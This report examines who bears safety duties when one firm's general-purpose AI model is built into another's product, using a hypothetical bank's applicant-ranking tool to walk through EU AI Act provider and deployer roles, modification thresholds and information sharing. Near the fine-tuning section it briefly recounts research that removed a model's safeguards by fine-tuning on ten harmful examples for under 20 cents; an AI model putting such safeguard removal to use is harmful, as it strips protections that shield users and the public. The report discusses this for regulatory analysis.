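# Who is responsible for safety when one firm's AI model is built into another firm's product

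## The firms in the chain and what each can see and control

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence do not train their own models. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different systems. Other organisations rent access to these models, often through a cloud service, and then build on them or pay a consultancy or software vendor to do so. OpenAI (2026) says more than one million businesses have adopted its products.

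This arrangement splits the work of keeping a system safe among several companies. One knows how the model behaves in tests, another knows what instructions the finished product gives it, and a third knows who uses the product and on whom. When the system harms somebody or a user abuses it, each company may have held part of the information needed to prevent that.

A firm that wanted a model to rank job applicants used to have one trained for that single task and tested against known outcomes. A general-purpose model is not built for a particular task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a firm can fine-tune such a model (train it further on the firm's own data) without knowing how the developer built it. The developer may not know that the firm has done this, or why.

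### A bank that ranks job applicants

In a hypothetical case, a European bank receives more job applications than its recruiters can read, so it hires a consultancy to build a tool that ranks the candidates for each vacancy. The consultancy opens an account with a cloud reseller, which hosts other companies' models and sells access to them, and chooses a general-purpose model there. The model developer deals with the reseller and has probably never heard of the bank. The bank's recruiters see the ranked list and decide whom to interview. The applicants may not know that a ranking exists.

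The consultancy is the integrator here and the bank is the client. (European law uses "provider" and "deployer" instead, and those words do not map neatly onto these roles.)

| Party | What it can change | What it can observe | Whom it has a contract with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in refusals, new versions, the rules of use | Its own test results; customers' requests only as far as the reseller passes them on | Cloud reseller |
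| Cloud reseller | Which models and versions it offers, filters, storage settings, access to the account | Who holds the account and how much it uses; the content of requests if it stores them | Model developer, consultancy |
| Consultancy | Instructions to the model, ranking criteria, links to the bank's data, the recruiters' screen | Nearly everything while it builds; after handover, what the bank lets it see | Cloud reseller, bank |
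| Bank | Who uses the tool, for which vacancies, how much the ranking counts, whether to switch it off | Applications, rankings, hiring decisions, complaints | Consultancy, recruiters |
| Recruiters | Whom to interview, and whether to follow the ranking | The list and the applications behind it | Bank, as employees |
| Applicants | Their own application | Usually only an invitation or a rejection | Nobody, unless the bank hires them |

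Small choices in the set-up change these entries. If the bank held the cloud account itself, for instance, it could read the request logs, and the consultancy would lose access to them when it left.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same spread of knowledge across AI supply chains in general, not only in banking. Developers know their models' limitations and failure modes, but not how those models are used. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. The client understands its own use best but may not know about faults that a firm further up the chain has already found. Microsoft, itself a large cloud reseller, helped fund the research, though the finding is not flattering to the company.

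### Three duties and where they come from

Safety work on a tool like this involves three duties. Preventing misuse means stopping people from using the system for something forbidden, or for something nobody designed or tested it to do, such as a recruiter asking it to guess which candidates are likely to take parental leave. Monitoring means watching the system in use to notice misuse, errors and gradual changes in its behaviour. Incident response means stopping the harm when something goes wrong, finding the cause, telling the people who need to know and repairing the system. A firm that does no monitoring will do little incident response either, because it will mostly learn of incidents from other people.

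Four things can oblige a firm to carry out these duties:

- **Statute.** For the bank this chiefly means data protection law and the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, which regulators enforce.
- **Usage policy.** The model developer publishes rules on what customers may and may not do with its models, and can cut off those who break them.
- **Contract.** Each firm can hold its direct partner to what the two of them signed.
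- **Liability law.** A court can order a firm to pay for harm it caused, including harm to people with whom it has no contract.

The AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as recruitment, as high-risk, and an organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions supplied with it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats this as one of the points where contract and statute overlap, because the limits that one firm writes down become the next firm's legal duty. A consultancy that writes the user manual for a bank's high-risk system can therefore place stricter legal duties on the bank than the consultancy may realise.

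Contracts allocate much of the remaining responsibility. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports a British expert group's view that AI raises no fundamental difficulty for contract law. The law firm sees the main difficulty as practical, because the parties have to write down clearly who is responsible for what in a chain with more participants than an ordinary technology purchase. To do that, they need to know who the participants are.

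### The accountability horizon

Firms often cannot see the whole chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the point beyond which a firm cannot see its "accountability horizon". A firm can generally know the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with in turn. Past that second step, it may know nothing about who is involved or where data goes. In one of the paper's examples, universities bought exam-proctoring software from a vendor that had repackaged Amazon's facial recognition.

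The bank is three steps from the model developer, with the consultancy and then the cloud reseller between them, so the developer is at the edge of what the bank can see. The developer is equally far from the bank, and further still from the applicants. Even if the bank knows exactly which model it is using, it has no access to the training data and may know little about how the developer tested the model.

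Cobbe and colleagues use this to argue against risk assessment. To assess a system's risks, a firm needs to know both how the model was made and how it will be used. The model developer doesn't know how it will be used, because its customers' uses are many and keep changing. The customer doesn't know how the model was made and cannot influence that. In many chains, then, no firm knows enough about both to assess the risks reliably, so a law that requires one of them to do so requires something the firm cannot do. Cobbe and colleagues wrote while the AI Act was still a draft, and warned that it could make downstream firms responsible for training and testing they had no part in. The final Act partly addresses this concern. As Teichmann notes, it places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models and requires them to supply information to the firms that build on those models.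 But that information goes down the chain, so the developer learns nothing new about the bank from it.

A firm that builds on a language model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. Several firms in one chain can each add their own. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias from such prompts, notes that each organisation sees only its own contribution, while the model responds to all of them together. The consultancy might tell the model to favour steady careers without having read an instruction added by a firm further up the chain. If the combination skews the rankings, neither firm can find the cause by reading only its own instructions.

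Reed and colleagues list faults of that kind, which belong to no single firm, as one of three reasons why a regulated firm such as a bank may be unaware of risks it is supposed to manage. The other two are that a supplier may know about a risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that a supplier may have created a risk without realising it.

How far each firm can see along the chain is partly a matter of choice. A supplier could disclose a fault that it keeps confidential, and a customer with enough bargaining power could insist on it, but few customers have that power. Cobbe and colleagues stress that a large supplier depends very little on any one customer, while the customer may rely on the supplier for an important function. This is why suppliers can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms and keep the right to change or withdraw the service. A bank has more bargaining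 power than a start-up, but in this example another firm negotiates with the reseller. The remedies that Cobbe and colleagues discuss include identity checks on new customers, like those banks perform, and technical monitoring for misuse, but they concede that these let a firm see only a step or two further along the chain.

The claim that firms can see only so far along these chains is inferred from how the chains are structured, and nobody has measured across the industry how far they actually see. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which tries to chart the relationships between AI companies, describes the empirical record of them as relatively underdeveloped.

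### Principles for dividing the work

If no firm sees the whole chain, somebody has to decide which part of the work each firm should do. Nearly everyone agrees that responsibilities should fit a company's role. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the software industry's trade group BSA, takes this position. But it is difficult to settle a dispute with this principle, because the dispute is usually about what the role includes.

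Teichmann offers four more specific principles:

- **Control:** the more a firm controls the design or working of a system, the more it should do to prevent harm. The model developer controls the training data and the built-in safeguards; the client controls who uses the system, for what, and with what human checks.
- **Foreseeability:** a duty should go to whoever can reasonably foresee a harm and prevent it. A developer can foresee that its language model might produce disinformation or help somebody write malicious software, whatever the customer's business.
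- **Benefit:** read plainly, this points to the firm that gains from the activity.
- **Capability:** this points to the firm with the skill and resources to act.

The AI Act relaxes some duties for developers who release a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. According to Teichmann, this is because a developer who has given the model away no longer controls its use, so the burden shifts to whoever adopts it. A developer can thus shed part of its responsibility by giving up control. This may be the only practical rule, but it is not obviously fair to the firm downstream.

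The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, divides responsibility by task. It assigns each task to the firm that has the information or ability to do something useful about it, or has substantially more of either than the other firms in the chain. This includes firms that have the opportunity to develop the ability, or reasonably believe they might. A bank therefore could not excuse itself from checking the rankings merely because it had never hired anyone who knew how.

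Under this rule, the model developer runs the tests that need direct access to the model or its training data, identifies foreseeable misuses, takes precautions against them, and passes information to the firms further down the chain. Those firms work out the risks of their particular use and ask for more information when they need it. They also report back up the chain any serious flaw or incident, including near misses, that could badly affect the model's other users. A firm that fine-tunes the model should also consider taking on some of the developer's tasks, because fine-tuning can give a model abilities that the original lacked.

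These principles agree on easy cases but give different answers in cases like this one. Six months after launch, the developer releases a new version of the model, the reseller switches customers over to it, and the bank's tool starts to rank people with career breaks lower than before.

If responsibility follows control, it falls first on the developer and the reseller, who made the change. It also falls on the consultancy, which could have built the tool to stay on the old version until somebody had tested the new one, and on the bank, whose recruiters decide how much the ranking counts. If it follows foreseeability, it falls more on the consultancy. The developer could expect the new version to behave differently somewhere, but the consultancy knew that a difference in this tool would put other people at the top of the list. If it follows benefit, it falls on the bank, because the tool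 saves its recruiters time. If it follows capability, it probably falls most on the developer, although the developer has never seen one of the bank's lists.

The Berkeley rule does not identify a single responsible firm either, because its criteria are information, capability or opportunity, and here different firms have different ones. A duty such as "monitoring" is too large to assign to one firm, so the rule works better when the duty is divided into tasks. The bank can compare this month's shortlists with last month's, so it should be the one to notice the shift. The consultancy can find the cause by running old applications through both versions, if it is still being paid to do so. Only the developer can warn everyone else who has built a ranking tool on the same model, and it can do that only if the bank or the consultancy reports the problem.

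Reed and colleagues reach a similar division by different reasoning. They would allocate responsibility by each firm's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, while leaving primary responsibility with the regulated firm, here the bank. This is practical because regulators and applicants can both identify the bank. The danger is that the other firms then leave it to manage the risk alone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points to evidence that software suppliers have in some settings shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this makes risk management less effective when those users lack practical control.

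### When the model developer is also the integrator

All of this assumes that the developer and the integrator are different companies, but in May 2026 the two largest American developers of business AI began setting up integration firms. On 4 May Anthropic announced a new services firm with the investment companies Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. A week later OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, with more than $4 billion of initial investment and an agreement to buy Tomoro, a consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists.

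The two ventures do much the same work under different ownership. OpenAI majority-owns and controls its Deployment Company, which it describes as an extension of itself. The Deployment Company's engineers work inside the client's organisation to design, build, test and launch systems that connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and internal controls. Anthropic's venture, since named Ode, is a standalone company backed by about $1.5 billion. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), Anthropic's engineers work with Ode's staff for mid-sized clients, including community banks, while consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte remain partners for the largest clients.

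Banks are already customers for this kind of work. Zhao Ying of the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, writes that an OpenAI engineer helped the Spanish bank BBVA build a credit risk analysis tool that the bank's own team had spent months on. A BBVA manager said accuracy rose from below 60% to 80% with a new design, which included AI agents that checked other agents' output. BBVA is also a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in the work appearing successful.

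The first separation to disappear is between the firm that knows the model and the firm that knows how it is used. If the bank in the example hired the Deployment Company instead of its consultancy, engineers with close access to the developer would write the ranking criteria. Control, foreseeability and capability would then all be reasons to hold one corporate group responsible, and the developer would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known what the customer was doing. It is less clear whether the developer's safety staff would learn anything. In its announcement, OpenAI promises clients a close connection to its research and product teams, but it presents this as a commercial advantage and does not mention incident reports or monitoring for misuse.

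A second separation, between the adviser and the seller, also weakens. An independent consultancy can recommend a rival's model, or tell the client that a language model is the wrong tool for ranking people. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, reports that Ode calls its approach "Claude-first", after Anthropic's model, and uses competitors' models where Claude is unsuitable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, sees combining building work with ownership of the model as the venture's advantage over traditional consultants. The combination helps safety by giving the integrator better information about the model, but it also gives the integrator less reason to ask the developer unwelcome questions on the client's behalf. Some established consultancies are no longer fully independent of developers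 either, since McKinsey, Capgemini and Bain & Company have invested in OpenAI's venture.

The bank in the example may soon have such a firm nearby. Anthropic and the London private equity group Hg plan to launch a European consultancy with hubs in London and Berlin by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* (2026). Its engineers might know the model as well as the developer does, but it would also be an independent company. The bank's contract would still be with the consultancy, and the applicants would still have no contract with anyone.

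## Which firm is the provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk system on one firm, its provider, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider is not necessarily the firm that knows the system best or could most easily fix it. A company can become a provider without realising it, for example by putting its own logo on a high-risk system that someone else built.

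Four questions settle most cases:

1. Is the product a model or a system?
2. If it is a system, is its use high-risk?
3. Under whose name does it first go on sale or into use?
4. Has anyone since changed it, or changed what it is for?

A firm needs to work out its role separately for each product. The same bank may be the deployer of a product it bought and the provider of one it commissioned, and it can be both for a single tool.

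### A model or a system

The Act's definitions are in *Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The Act treats a general-purpose model separately from an AI system, which takes in data and infers from it how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. In the bank's example, the model becomes part of a system when the consultancy adds a screen for recruiters, ranking criteria and a link to the bank's files.

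The model developer is the provider of the model. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must keep technical documentation, tell firms that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The provider of the ranking tool is the consultancy or the bank, not the developer.

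The Act has no obvious category for a cloud reseller that sells access to another firm's model. On the Act's wording, the reseller is not the model's provider, because the model carries the developer's name, nor is it a distributor, because a distributor makes an AI *system* available. This holds at least until the reseller adds enough of its own to turn the model into a system.

### Whether the use is high-risk

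Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, so the bank's tool is very likely high-risk.

Systems in a listed area are exempt if they pose no significant risk, such as those that only do preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption does not cover profiling, which means evaluating people automatically from their personal data, and ranking job applicants is hard to describe as anything else. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. The market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the rules, can disagree that the exemption applies and require corrections.

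Office assistants are harder to classify than ranking tools. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Its human resources staff still rank candidates by hand, but they may ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company the provider of a high-risk system. If it is, a great many employers will become providers because of software they bought for writing letters. If it isn't, a bank could get something close to a ranking out of a chat window without taking on any of a provider's duties. (Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other members supported or commented on.)

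AI agents make it harder to identify the provider. An assistant that plans its own work and uses other software might start to sort applications even though nobody deployed it for that purpose. Schnurr thinks the Act's rule on changes of purpose fits such a system poorly, because the rule presupposes that a firm chose the purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, include practical examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

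### Whose name is on it

Under Article 3(3), a firm is the provider of a system if it develops the system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The law firm Stephenson Harwood treats these as two conditions and says a firm must meet both.

The bank appears to meet the conditions for being a provider. It had the system developed, because it ordered the tool and paid the consultancy to build it. Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use to a deployer "or for own use", so the bank need not sell the tool. If the recruiters' screen carries the bank's name, the bank has put the tool into service under that name and is the provider. It is also the deployer, since its recruiters use the tool under its authority. Mishcon de Reya's *Are you a provider or deployer of an AI system* supports this reading, because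 it treats a provider as responsible whether or not that firm designed or developed the system.

Many clients will not expect this, and there is a reasonable argument against it. The consultancy developed the system in the ordinary sense and then gave it to the bank. Supplying a system "for first use directly to the deployer" is the other way of putting it into service. On this reading, the words about having a system developed are meant for companies that sell what their subcontractors make, and a bank that only uses a tool internally is a deployer. That result would also be sensible, because the consultancy knows how the ranking works, while the bank may have nobody who could write the technical documentation.

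The weak point in the argument is that the consultancy is the provider only if it supplied the tool under its own name or trademark, and it has little reason to brand a one-off internal tool. A firm that has a system developed can also be the provider without selling it, so the definition fits the bank better if the bank's name is on the tool. The consultancy is the provider if its name is on the screen, the manual and the compliance documents. The definition does not settle who the provider is when the tool carries only a label such as "Candidate ranking". No court has had to decide, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

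The parties can reduce the doubt before launch. A provider must draw up a declaration of conformity, which states that the system meets the Act's requirements, and by doing so it assumes responsibility for compliance. If the bank wants the consultancy to be the provider, the consultancy should put its own brand on the tool, sign the declaration and supply the tool as its own product. Calling the consultancy "the provider" in a contract while the bank's logo stays on the screen probably achieves little, because the definition depends on what the firms do.

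### Becoming the provider later

A firm that was not the provider at the start can become one. Article 25(1), in the version of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, gives three triggers:

- **Rebranding:** a firm puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- **Substantial modification:** a firm substantially changes such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
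- **Change of purpose:** a firm changes what a system is for, so that a system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose AI systems.

In each case the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, although it usually has to help its successor.

The rebranding rule applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations otherwise. A bank that puts its logo on a vendor's finished ranking product can therefore arrange by contract for the vendor to keep the provider's obligations. The wording does not settle whether a regulator must respect that contract or whether the contract only lets the bank hold the vendor to its promise, so a cautious bank would plan for the latter. The rules on substantial modification and change of purpose contain no such phrase. A bank that triggers one of them can pay another firm to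 do a provider's work, but the bank remains the provider.

The exception for contracts does not help the bank with its commissioned tool either. The exception covers only the rebranding of a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service, and this tool did not exist before the bank ordered it.

Schnurr gives an example of a change of purpose that is close to the bank's case. A company licenses a general-purpose system and sends it a job description and a batch of CVs, along with a carefully written instruction template. The system returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has made no technical change to the system it licensed.

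Schnurr's company builds its system itself, whereas in the running example the bank chose the purpose and the consultancy wrote the instructions. Article 25 does not settle which of them "modified" the purpose. It may not apply at all, because its rule on modified purposes covers systems and the consultancy started from a model. But the ranking tool is a new system either way, so Article 3(3) directly determines who its provider is.

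| Arrangement | Likely provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bank commissions a tool and launches it internally under the bank's name | Bank | It had the system developed and put it into service for its own use |
| The consultancy sells the same ranking product to several banks under the consultancy's name | Consultancy | It developed and marketed the system; each bank is a deployer |
| The bank buys that product and replaces the consultancy's logo with its own | Bank | Rebranding, though a contract may leave the obligations with the consultancy |
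| The bank buys a general-purpose assistant and sets it up to rank applicants | Bank | Change of purpose |
| The consultancy later adds video analysis that nobody planned for to the bank's tool | Probably the consultancy | Substantial modification |

### When a change is substantial

The last row of the table depends on the definition of a substantial modification. A change qualifies only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment (the provider's check, before launch, that the system meets the requirements). The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

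Schnurr considers a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department later uses it to assess existing employees for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification, because they alter the tool's purpose and add data and functions that nobody assessed. The retailer would then become the provider.

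Smaller changes are harder to judge. Schnurr gives four:

- the retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies, without adding data or functions;
- it retrains the tool every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift how the tool treats different groups;
- it changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using settings that the vendor provided;
- the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the predictions.

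Any of these changes might alter who gets an interview. Whether a change counts as substantial depends heavily on what the first assessment covered. A provider that assessed the tool for all vacancies and a stated range of weights can allow its customers to make those changes. If it assessed the tool only for shop assistants, more of its customers risk becoming providers themselves. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since it determines which firm will have to reassess the tool later. A client should therefore read the scope of the assessment as well as the list of features before it buys.

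The new model version that makes the bank's tool rank people with career breaks lower is probably a routine update if the initial assessment planned for version changes and the rankings stay within the limits it set. The update could be a substantial modification if the assessment assumed one fixed version, but it is then unclear who made the modification. The change came from the developer and the reseller, but it would be odd to make either the provider of a recruitment system that it may not know exists. Schnurr raises as an open question how model updates relate to the high-risk systems built on those models.

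A change to one AI system can also cause problems in others that nobody changed. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and a risk score from one of them feeds into others. The scoring system's vendor recalibrates it on newer patients, which improves its accuracy, and the update stays within a plan the vendor declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the systems that receive the score now get inputs outside the range their vendors tested. The same could happen at the bank if its ranking fed a second tool that decided which applicants should take an online test.

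Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and cites EU guidance on medical software as a precedent. General product-safety guidance already makes reassessing a modified product slightly easier, because the provider need not repeat tests on parts that the modification did not affect.

### What each role involves

Providers and deployers differ mostly in how many obligations they have. The provider's obligations start with Article 16, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, and the deployer's come from the European Commission's *Article 26*.

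| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Manages risks, checks data quality, tests accuracy and robustness, designs the tool so that people can oversee it, writes the technical documentation and the instructions for use | Assigns oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| Formal steps | Runs a quality management system, completes the conformity assessment, signs the declaration, applies the CE mark, registers itself and the tool | Uses the provider's information for any data protection impact assessment it owes; registers its use if it is a public authority |
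| In use | Monitors the tool after launch and corrects it if it does not comply | Follows the instructions, monitors the tool, supplies relevant and sufficiently representative data where it controls the data |
| Records | Keeps the technical documentation | Keeps the automatic logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| Informing people | Puts its name and contact details on the tool or its documents | Tells applicants that it is using the tool; tells employees and their representatives before using it on them at work |

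The provider of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment, and no outside body has to approve the tool. This makes the process cheaper, but it also means that a bank that does not realise it is the provider may launch the tool with no assessment, and nobody would necessarily stop it.

If the bank is both provider and deployer, it must do everything in both columns. It can hire the consultancy to write the documentation and run the tests. It depends on its suppliers for facts about the model, and Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with them on information and assistance. The bank, as deployer, must tell the applicants about the tool whichever firm is the provider.

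Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or some insurance decisions. The bank would have to do this assessment for a credit-scoring system but probably not for a recruitment tool. The Commission published a draft template for the assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

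### Altering the model itself

If the consultancy fine-tunes the model on the bank's past applications, it changes the model as well as building a system around it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify who is then responsible for the altered model, or how large a change creates a new one. The Commission tried to resolve this on 18 July 2025 with guidelines for providers of general-purpose models. Under these guidelines, a firm that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

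Suppose that training the original took 5×10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that serve as the unit of computing effort. The threshold is a third of that:

5×10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7×10^25 operations

Now suppose that the model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and that the consultancy fine-tunes it on one billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common approximation allows six operations per parameter per token:

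6 × 10^11 parameters × 10^9 tokens = 6×10^20 operations

The threshold is about 28,000 times higher than this. If each application is 2,000 tokens long, a billion tokens is half a million applications, which is already a lot for one bank. The consultancy would need about 28 trillion tokens, or 14 billion applications, to cross the threshold.

The consultancy may not know how much computation the original model took, since developers do not always publish the figure. In that case, the guidelines provide a substitute threshold, which for models with "systemic risk", the Act's top tier, is one third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. The fine-tuning in this example would still be more than 5,000 times too small to reach it.

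Hardly any ordinary clients or integrators will become model providers in this way. One that did would have duties only for its own modification. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of adding details of the new data sources and methods to the original developer's documentation.

The main criticism of the threshold is that it measures the size of a change rather than its effect. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Several of the changes that Schnurr says can alter a high-risk system's risks, such as revising the system prompt or reconfiguring a filter, need almost no compute, so they are negligible by the Commission's measure.

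Defenders of the threshold can reply that a firm can calculate in advance whether it will reach it, whereas a test based on harm would require every small company that fine-tunes a model to assess the model's dangers before knowing whether the rules applied. The threshold is also only an "indicative criterion", as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, so it leaves some room for judgement. Their best argument is that the system-level rules still apply. If fine-tuning makes the bank's tool discriminate, the tool's provider must deal with the problem, however little computing the fine-tuning took.

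That last argument works for recruitment because recruitment is high-risk, but it doesn't work for a firm that removes a model's refusals and offers the result as a general chatbot. That firm has not crossed the compute threshold, and its chatbot may not be high-risk, so it could have few duties for the change. The reply about cost is also weaker than it looks, because a modifier's duties cover only its own modification. A lower threshold for changes that remove safeguards would close some of the gap without making every fine-tuner a full model provider, though someone would have to define what counts as a safeguard.

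### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these main dates:

| Date | What applies |
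|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the model providers' duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
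| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. A provider preparing now has to interpret many of the requirements without the standards meant to explain them in detail.

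The bank therefore has until December 2027, and possibly longer. Article 111 largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply, until somebody significantly changes their design. This gives the bank a reason to launch early and to avoid redesigning the tool afterwards, even if a redesign would make it fairer. The exemption covers only the AI Act's high-risk rules, so the bank still has to comply with data protection and discrimination law.

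### Who enforces the rules

National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the Omnibus gave supervision of some to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that also oversees general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same provider, or providers within the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model it is built on. The Office does not have this role for AI in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice or many regulated products, or for certain systems from financial institutions.

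In the running example the developer and the consultancy are unrelated, so a national authority is responsible for supervision. This would probably be the ordinary market surveillance authority, not the bank's financial supervisor, because the exception for financial institutions covers AI directly connected with their financial services, and hiring AI is not. If the authority cannot obtain information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

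The answer changes if the bank hires the OpenAI Deployment Company, which OpenAI controls. If that company supplied the ranking tool as provider, the AI Office would supervise it, while the bank as deployer would remain under the national authority. If the bank launched the tool under its own name, the bank would be the provider. The AI Office would then probably lose its exclusive role, because the model and the system would have providers in different corporate groups, even though OpenAI's group had built both.

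### The missing guidelines

Schnurr reports that in June 2026 the AI Office was still developing guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Neither set appears to have been published by late November. In a round-up dated 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reports the consultation on the rights-assessment template but no guidelines on either subject. Firms are therefore signing contracts without official guidance on whether a new model version or a changed scoring weight makes someone a provider, although the tools they cover will still be in use in December 2027.

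### Colorado's different dividing line

Some US states also divide duties between the firm that builds an AI system and the firm that uses it. The best-known example is Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, from 2024. It defines a developer as a firm doing business in the state that develops an AI system or intentionally and substantially modifies one, regardless of whose name is on the product. The consultancy would therefore be a developer and the bank a deployer. Both would have to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The consultancy would have to give the bank documentation, and the bank would have to assess the tool's impact, tell applicants about the tool, and give those it rejected an explanation and a chance to appeal. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026, which gave it another session to revise the law. The 2024 wording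 is therefore a useful contrast with the EU's approach, but not a reliable statement of a Colorado employer's present duties.

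## Getting safety information from upstream suppliers

The provider of a high-risk system has to declare that the whole system meets the AI Act's requirements, including the parts that other firms made. Suppose the consultancy has put its own name on the bank's ranking tool and is therefore the provider. It wrote the ranking criteria and built the recruiters' screen, so it can document those easily. But it rents the model that does most of the ranking, and all it knows about that model is what its suppliers disclose and what its own tests show.

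The consultancy can learn a good deal by testing the tool. It could run 200 old applications through it twice, once as written and once with a two-year career break added, and count how many candidates drop down the list. This would show whether the tool penalises career breaks, but not why, and the result would hold only for the version of the model tested. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), another paper for the think tank CERRE, similarly argues that a provider can in principle test the finished system alone, but that facts about the model help it find the cause of a weakness. Tests cannot reveal other facts, such as how the developer checked its training data or whether another employer's tool built on the same model has already gone wrong.

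Three provisions of the Act give a builder some claim to these facts:

| Provision | Who owes the information | What the builder gets | Applies to recruitment tools from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | The model developer | Standard documentation of the model | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 25(2) | The first provider of a system that another firm has since become the provider of | Documentation, known weaknesses, access for testing | 2 December 2027 |
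| Article 25(4) | Any firm that supplies part of a high-risk system | Whatever the two firms' written agreement specifies | 2 December 2027 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, set the later date. Until then, a consultancy has a legal right only to the standard documentation from its suppliers and has to bargain for the rest.

### The model's standard documentation

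Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to make documentation available to firms that intend to build the model into their systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own duties. It must contain at least the items in Annex XII. The Article's wording doesn't require a contract between the two firms, so the consultancy can ask the developer directly even though it has signed only with the reseller.

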